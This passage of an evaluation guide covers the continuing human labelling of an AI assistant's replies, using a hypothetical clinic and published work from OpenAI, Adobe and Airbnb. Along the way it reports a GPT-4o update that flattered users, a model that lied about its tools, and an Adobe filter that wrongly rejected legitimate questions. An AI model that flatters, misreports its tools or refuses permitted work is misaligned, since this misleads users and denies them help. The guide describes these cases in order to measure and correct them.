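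A better grader makes such large errors less likely but doesn't rule out smaller ones. On mathematics questions, the grader judged both models moderately well and the models were almost equally accurate, yet using the same error rates for both still produced a clear but false difference of 9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model before comparing the models, and reporting those rates with their intervals. The clinic should therefore label a new random sample after every significant change to the assistant, and recheck the grader when the nurses' guide changes or patients begin asking about something new.

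Between changes, a nurse could spend five hours a month reading 50 randomly chosen conversations that the grader failed and 50 that it passed. If the grader is performing as it did in the test, she should find about 27 real failures among those it failed and at most one or two among those it passed. If she finds 15 or fewer in the first group, or three or more in the second, the clinic should repeat the full test before it publishes another corrected rate.

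## Using the labels again as the assistant changes

The clinic's developers spend a month fixing the problems the nurses found. They correct the page about fasting, repair the failed booking requests, and instruct the assistant to check every report of severe pain for signs of an emergency. They can't use the 400 settled labels to learn whether the new version is better, because those labels apply to replies the old version wrote. But the clinic can give the new version the same patient messages and have the nurses judge its replies by the same standard.

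### Three collections for three jobs

A *regression set* holds cases, mostly confirmed failures, that developers rerun on every new version to see whether a fixed fault has come back. The headache conversation belongs in it, with a note that any acceptable reply must send the patient to emergency care. The set also needs cases where the assistant might wrongly recommend emergency care, such as a mild headache after a day at a screen, because otherwise an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score.

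To compare versions more broadly, the clinic needs a reference set with a known mix of ordinary conversations, such as its 400. It should keep this set unchanged for a stated period, so that any change in score comes from the assistant and not from the questions.

Neither collection can reveal a failure that began last week. The clinic needs to sample recent conversations to find such failures and to estimate reliably how often the assistant fails now.

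Stored cases cost money to maintain. The hamel.dev guide suggests retiring checks that always pass, or running them less often, starting with the most expensive. That makes sense for checks of tone or formatting. But the clinic should keep the cases in which the assistant missed an emergency, even if it now always passes them, because rerunning a few dozen cases is cheap and the fault could kill someone if it returned.

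### How far a conversation can be replayed

Suppose the new version answers the headache patient by asking whether the pain came on suddenly. In the log, she next thanks the assistant for its advice about paracetamol. Nobody knows how she would have answered the new question, so the replay has to stop at the new reply.

When a conversation is long, the clinic can choose which message the test case ends on. The woman with the sore calf wrote six messages, and the developers could test the new version's reply to any of them. If they end the case on her fifth message, when she mentions being out of breath, the history given to the new version includes the old assistant's offer of a routine appointment for a swollen calf. This tests whether the new version can correct an earlier mistake, but it might never have made that mistake itself. The clinic could store the conversation as two cases, one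 ending just before the old assistant's first bad reply and the other just before its worst.

OpenAI uses the same method on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with one version of ChatGPT, kept everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and had the next version write the reply. Language models graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools. The researchers used the rate of each behaviour as a forecast and, after each release, compared it with the rate that the same graders found in live traffic.

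When the rate of a kind of behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it collects from past failures, did so in 7 of the 13, about as well as a coin toss. The clinic should therefore be wary of using its regression set to forecast whether failures will become more or less common.

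The replays were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They also underestimated one fault by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, a problem the clinic could also face. An appointment that was free in March will be gone by May, so a replay in May needs a copy of the March calendar. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

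Researchers who study recommendation systems have an older way to evaluate a new system from old logs. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) describes giving each logged conversation a weight:

weight = probability that the new system would act this way / probability that the old system would

If the old system recommended a film 20% of the time and the new one would recommend it 40% of the time, each conversation with that film gets a weight of two. This works for a short list of films. But an assistant that writes free text will almost never repeat a reply word for word, so the weights would be close to zero for nearly every conversation.

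A language model can also play the patient and continue the conversation after the new reply. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026, OpenAI added such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because some problems emerge only over long exchanges. Like Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, these simulated users may poorly predict how often real conversations fail, but they can reveal failures that appear later.

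### The clinic's second cycle

The developers replay all 400 stored conversations with the new version. They cut each failed conversation just before the reply that the nurses failed, and each passed conversation just before the reply to the patient's main question. The new version writes the next reply in each conversation, and the nurses label these 400 new replies.

| Result | Flagged (with a warning signal) | Unflagged | Total |
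|---|---|---|---|
| Failed before, passes now | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Failed before, still fails | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Passed before, fails now | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Passed before, still passes | 138 | 188 | 326 |

The new version passes 50 of the 68 conversations that the old version failed, and fails 6 of the 332 that the old version passed. Failures have fallen from 68 to 24, a drop of 65%. This overstates the improvement across all traffic, because most of the repaired conversations come from the flagged group, which makes up only a tenth of the traffic. The new version fails 16 of the 200 flagged conversations (8%) and 8 of the 200 unflagged ones (4%). Weighted by traffic, its failure rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%, compared with 6.6% before. The rate in the unflagged group is still 4%, because the new version broke as many of those conversations as it repaired.

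The fall of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, even though both versions answered the same patients, so the replay is consistent with no improvement in the overall rate. It is still very useful because the developers can read the six new failures. If four of them involve patients with everyday aches whom the assistant now sends to hospital, the new instruction about severe pain is too broad.

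Some of the 50 repairs may be due to chance. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, and the clinic selected these 68 cases because the old version happened to fail them. To check for this, the developers can rerun the old version and shuffle its replies with the new ones before the nurses label them. If the old version passes 12 of its 68 earlier failures and fails 3 of its 332 earlier passes, about 12 of the 50 repairs and 3 of the 6 new failures could be due to chance.

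Dangerous cases need several runs each, because a fault that appears in 30% of replies has a 70% chance of being missed in one run but only a 3% chance of being missed in ten.

Even a perfect replay can't show how patients respond to the new version or what they will ask next month. For that, the clinic has to compare fresh random samples from each version. The number of conversations it needs per version is approximately

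*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 6.6% to 4.4%, the result is about 1,680 conversations per version. At three minutes each, the nurses would need 168 hours to read both samples, at a cost of $8,400.

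With only 400 conversations per version, the clinic would have about a 28% chance of detecting the fall. If the new version had halved the failure rate to 3.3%, about 670 per version would be enough. Detecting a fall from 6.6% to 6.0% would take about 26,000, more than the clinic's monthly traffic. Using PPI++ to combine the nurses' labels with those of a good automatic grader might reduce the 1,680 to about 1,050, but the clinic would have to recheck the grader on the new version.

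The two samples should also come from the same weeks, with patients assigned to a version at random. Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of bad behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made after release, but a clinic that compared March with May would face the same problem. The clinic shouldn't keep patients on a version that misses emergencies just to get a cleaner comparison, so it would have to fix that fault in both versions first.

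The clinic doesn't have the resources to run this test for most releases. It could instead require that the assistant passes ten runs of every stored emergency and that the replay reveals no new dangerous failure. It could then label 400 fresh conversations a month. After four months, it would have nearly enough to detect the fall, provided the assistant hadn't changed again.

### Adobe's programme

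Adobe developed its severity scheme because early customers were happier than its error rate suggested they should be. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, report that an early version of the assistant had an error rate above 50%, but that customers didn't seem to perceive it as that high. The company concluded that people tolerate some errors much better than others:

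- A *severity 2* error is visible, and the user can get the right answer by rephrasing the question.
- A *severity 1* error is also visible, but the user can't get past it. A generic error message is an example.
- A *severity 0* error is a convincing wrong answer, which the user has no reason to question.

User feedback couldn't have supplied these distinctions, because customers gave no feedback on 76% of interactions and about 30% of the feedback came from one person. So after training exercises, non-experts labelled large numbers of masked conversations, with several people on each task. Experts who knew how the assistant was built then studied samples of the errors and decided what to change.

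In one example, the assistant often gave convincing answers to questions outside its scope. The team added a program to detect such questions, and severity 0 errors of this kind fell from 21.6% to 6.2% of the total. But the program also rejected some legitimate questions. The team couldn't quickly make it more precise, so it let users override a rejection, which turned a severity 1 error into a severity 2 error. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, so they help show how the team worked but are less reliable as evidence of how much it achieved. The clinic could similarly give its overcautious assistant a button that connects the patient to the duty nurse.

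As traffic grew, Adobe could no longer label every interaction. Maharaj and colleagues describe a sampling method that represents each question and answer as numbers, as in clustering. It then picks a sample whose weighted total closely matches the total for all the traffic. In their tests, 300 interactions chosen this way gave estimates as accurate as 415 chosen at random. Across sample sizes, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 20% to 30%, saving about a day of an expert's work.

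Near the end of each quarter, experts label a new sample and divide it into a development set and a smaller holdout set. Any team can use the development set while building a feature, but teams may not use the holdout set until the final test before launch, when Adobe compares the new version's errors with those of the live one. Adobe adds each quarter's conversations to the existing sets, so the sets change gradually.

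To check that a new feature hasn't broken anything else, developers replay the stored conversations and look for changes automatically. People then focus on those where a reply or an internal decision changed. If the clinic's new version gave essentially the same reply in 250 of the 400 conversations, the nurses could label only the other 150, which would take 7.5 hours instead of 20. The comparison would have to be strict, because a reply that loses only the sentence about calling an ambulance is still very similar to the original.

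After a launch, Adobe can reuse the labels from the final test for the holdout set, but the development set may need a larger round of labelling. There is good evidence that a large company can run such a programme, but neither paper gives error rates over time, so there is little evidence of how much it improved the assistant.

### The sycophancy release

A new version can do well on every stored case and still have a fault that none of them covers. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI had tested many of the update's changes separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. That is a good reason to test the whole release as well as its parts.

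OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only their vague doubt to weigh against its favourable metrics.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative.

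Labelling can help the clinic act on nurses' doubts by measuring how serious they are. Suppose two nurses try a new version of the assistant and find it unusually eager to reassure people. The clinic mixes 100 replies from the old version with 100 from the new one and asks other nurses whether each reply is more reassuring than the facts justify. If they say yes for 8 of the old replies and 21 of the new ones, the difference is probably real, and the clinic can add excessive reassurance to its regression set as a new failure category.

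### Three measures of the same model

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its replies to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process in which the company defines the possible harms, begins to measure them, has outside experts review its definitions, changes the model and the product, and measures again.

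OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly.

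More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated models or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies. The table shows their results next to OpenAI's two other measures of the updated model.

| Area | Undesired replies, as rated by clinicians (compared with GPT-4o) | Undesired replies in live traffic (compared with August's GPT-5) | Share of replies passing an automated test (August's GPT-5 to the update) |
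|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | about 80% fewer | 50% to 97% |

All three measures show an improvement, but they don't all estimate the same quantity. The clinicians compared the update with an older model on conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The live figures are estimates from recent traffic.

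The rise from 27% to 92% is impressive but easy to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the test around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies, so the August model was bound to score badly. The clinic's 68 stored failures have the same bias. The old assistant scores 0% on them by definition and the new one scores 74%, but the estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic fell only from 6.6% to 4.4%.

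The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. As with Penda Health's physicians, such disagreement can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician has an independent 15% chance of giving the wrong rating. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 40% to 10%, the share the clinicians rated undesired would fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would look like a 49% reduction. Random errors could therefore explain part of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the others, but it is impossible to say how much because OpenAI's baselines differ.

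OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, and its 2026 reports support this. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

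The numbers 39% and 52% also appear in the 2025 results, but as reductions in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians, whereas in 2026 they are increases in safe replies on internal tests. If safe replies rise from 40% to 60%, for example, that is a 50% increase, but unsafe replies fall by only a third. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from live use, which adds another baseline. Because the measures and baselines differ, multiplying these percentages together would not give the total improvement since 2025. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the old and new models on the same cases with the same graders.

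### How stored sets go bad

The most obvious problem is that people start asking for different things. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. The resulting failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of those in live traffic, surprisingly close for conversations two to three years old. But for six kinds of failure connected with tools and multi-step tasks, the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old conversations can still be useful for testing ordinary chat, but they are a poor test of abilities that assistants have gained since. If the clinic lets its assistant renew prescriptions from June, its conversations from March will hardly test that ability.

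Sometimes the right answer changes instead. A stored reply that tells patients to ring before six o'clock stops being correct when the clinic starts closing at five. The clinic should record which of its pages each label depends on, so that whoever edits a page can find the affected cases. It should also date each version of the set and keep the old ones. When a patient has a conversation deleted, the clinic can recalculate earlier scores without it.

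Developers can also fit the assistant too closely to the stored cases, as they can with an automatic grader. Suppose the clinic had hidden a random quarter of its 400 conversations, including 17 of the 68 failures, before the developers saw any of the nurses' findings. If the new version passes 42 of the 51 failures the developers could study (82%) but only 8 of the 17 hidden ones (47%), many of the fixes work only for the conversations the developers read. The overall result, 50 of 68, would not show this difference. Like the grader's final test, the hidden portion becomes less reliable as developers respond to its results.

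The assistant can also learn the cases directly if they leak into its training. This could easily happen if the clinic used the nurses' corrected replies as training examples. The assistant might then answer the headache patient correctly but miss the same emergency described in different words. The clinic should keep the reference set out of any training data and out of the assistant's instructions, and check whether its model supplier may train on conversations. The clinic can also have a nurse reword 20 cases. If the assistant passes 19 of the originals but only 12 of the reworded versions, it has probably memorised the originals.

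When the labelling guide changes, whether through criteria drift or a deliberate rewrite, the clinic can use the conversations that nurses relabel to convert between old and new failure rates. If the nurses mark 12 of 200 conversations as failures under the old guide and 16 of the same 200 under the new one, a reported rate of 8% corresponds to 6% on the old scale. The two-point difference is rough because it depends on four conversations, and it could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to five points.

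A fixed schedule makes this easier to manage. The clinic could replace the oldest 100 of its 400 reference conversations every quarter, so that none would stay for more than a year. Each edition would then share 300 conversations with the one before, and the clinic could use those to compare versions of the assistant. New failures can go into the regression set as soon as the nurses confirm them.

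### Labels from staff at work

Airbnb tried collecting labels continuously instead of in separate rounds. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 Airbnb support staff labelled an AI system's suggestions while helping customers in the United States. For each message, the system retrieved documents and drafted two replies. The staff member chose the better reply, recorded whether they would use it and why, judged whether the documents were relevant, and listed any missing information.

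The staff each labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000. At the median times for the four steps, a case took about six minutes, so labelling took each person roughly an hour a day, though some cases took far longer. Zhao and colleagues report that these workers stayed about as productive as coworkers who did no labelling. Each update of the models took three months under Airbnb's previous process, which used spreadsheets and separate annotation software, and weeks under the new one.

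The paper also reports that "agreement" rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for the choice between replies and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of documents. Reviewers measured this by checking whether a person's labels matched what that person then did for the customer, so it isn't inter-rater agreement. Someone who trusted a wrong document and passed on its advice would count as consistent. The increase is therefore good evidence that people labelled more carefully when the case was in front of them, but weaker evidence that their labels were correct.

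Airbnb used the labels mainly to train its models. It trained on the earliest 90% of cases and tested on the latest 10%, a sensible way to prevent leakage. Models trained on the new labels scored 0.713 for helpfulness, compared with 0.691 for those trained on the old process's labels and 0.658 for the original system. But the test cases also came from the new process, which may have favoured the models trained on its labels.

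In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues tested whether staff had to label during the conversation or could wait until it ended. Timing hardly mattered for three of the four steps. For missing information, the agreement score was 76.5% when staff labelled immediately and 63.9% when they waited, probably because those who waited forgot what they had looked up.

The clinic's duty nurse could do something similar when the assistant transfers a conversation to her. She already has to read it, and noting which fact or page the assistant lacked would take a few seconds. Her notes would supply new regression cases every week. They couldn't replace the random sample, because they would leave out conversations where the assistant failed to detect a problem. The clinic should also watch for fatigue, which Zhao and colleagues consider a risk because their trial was too short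 to show whether careful labelling lasts.
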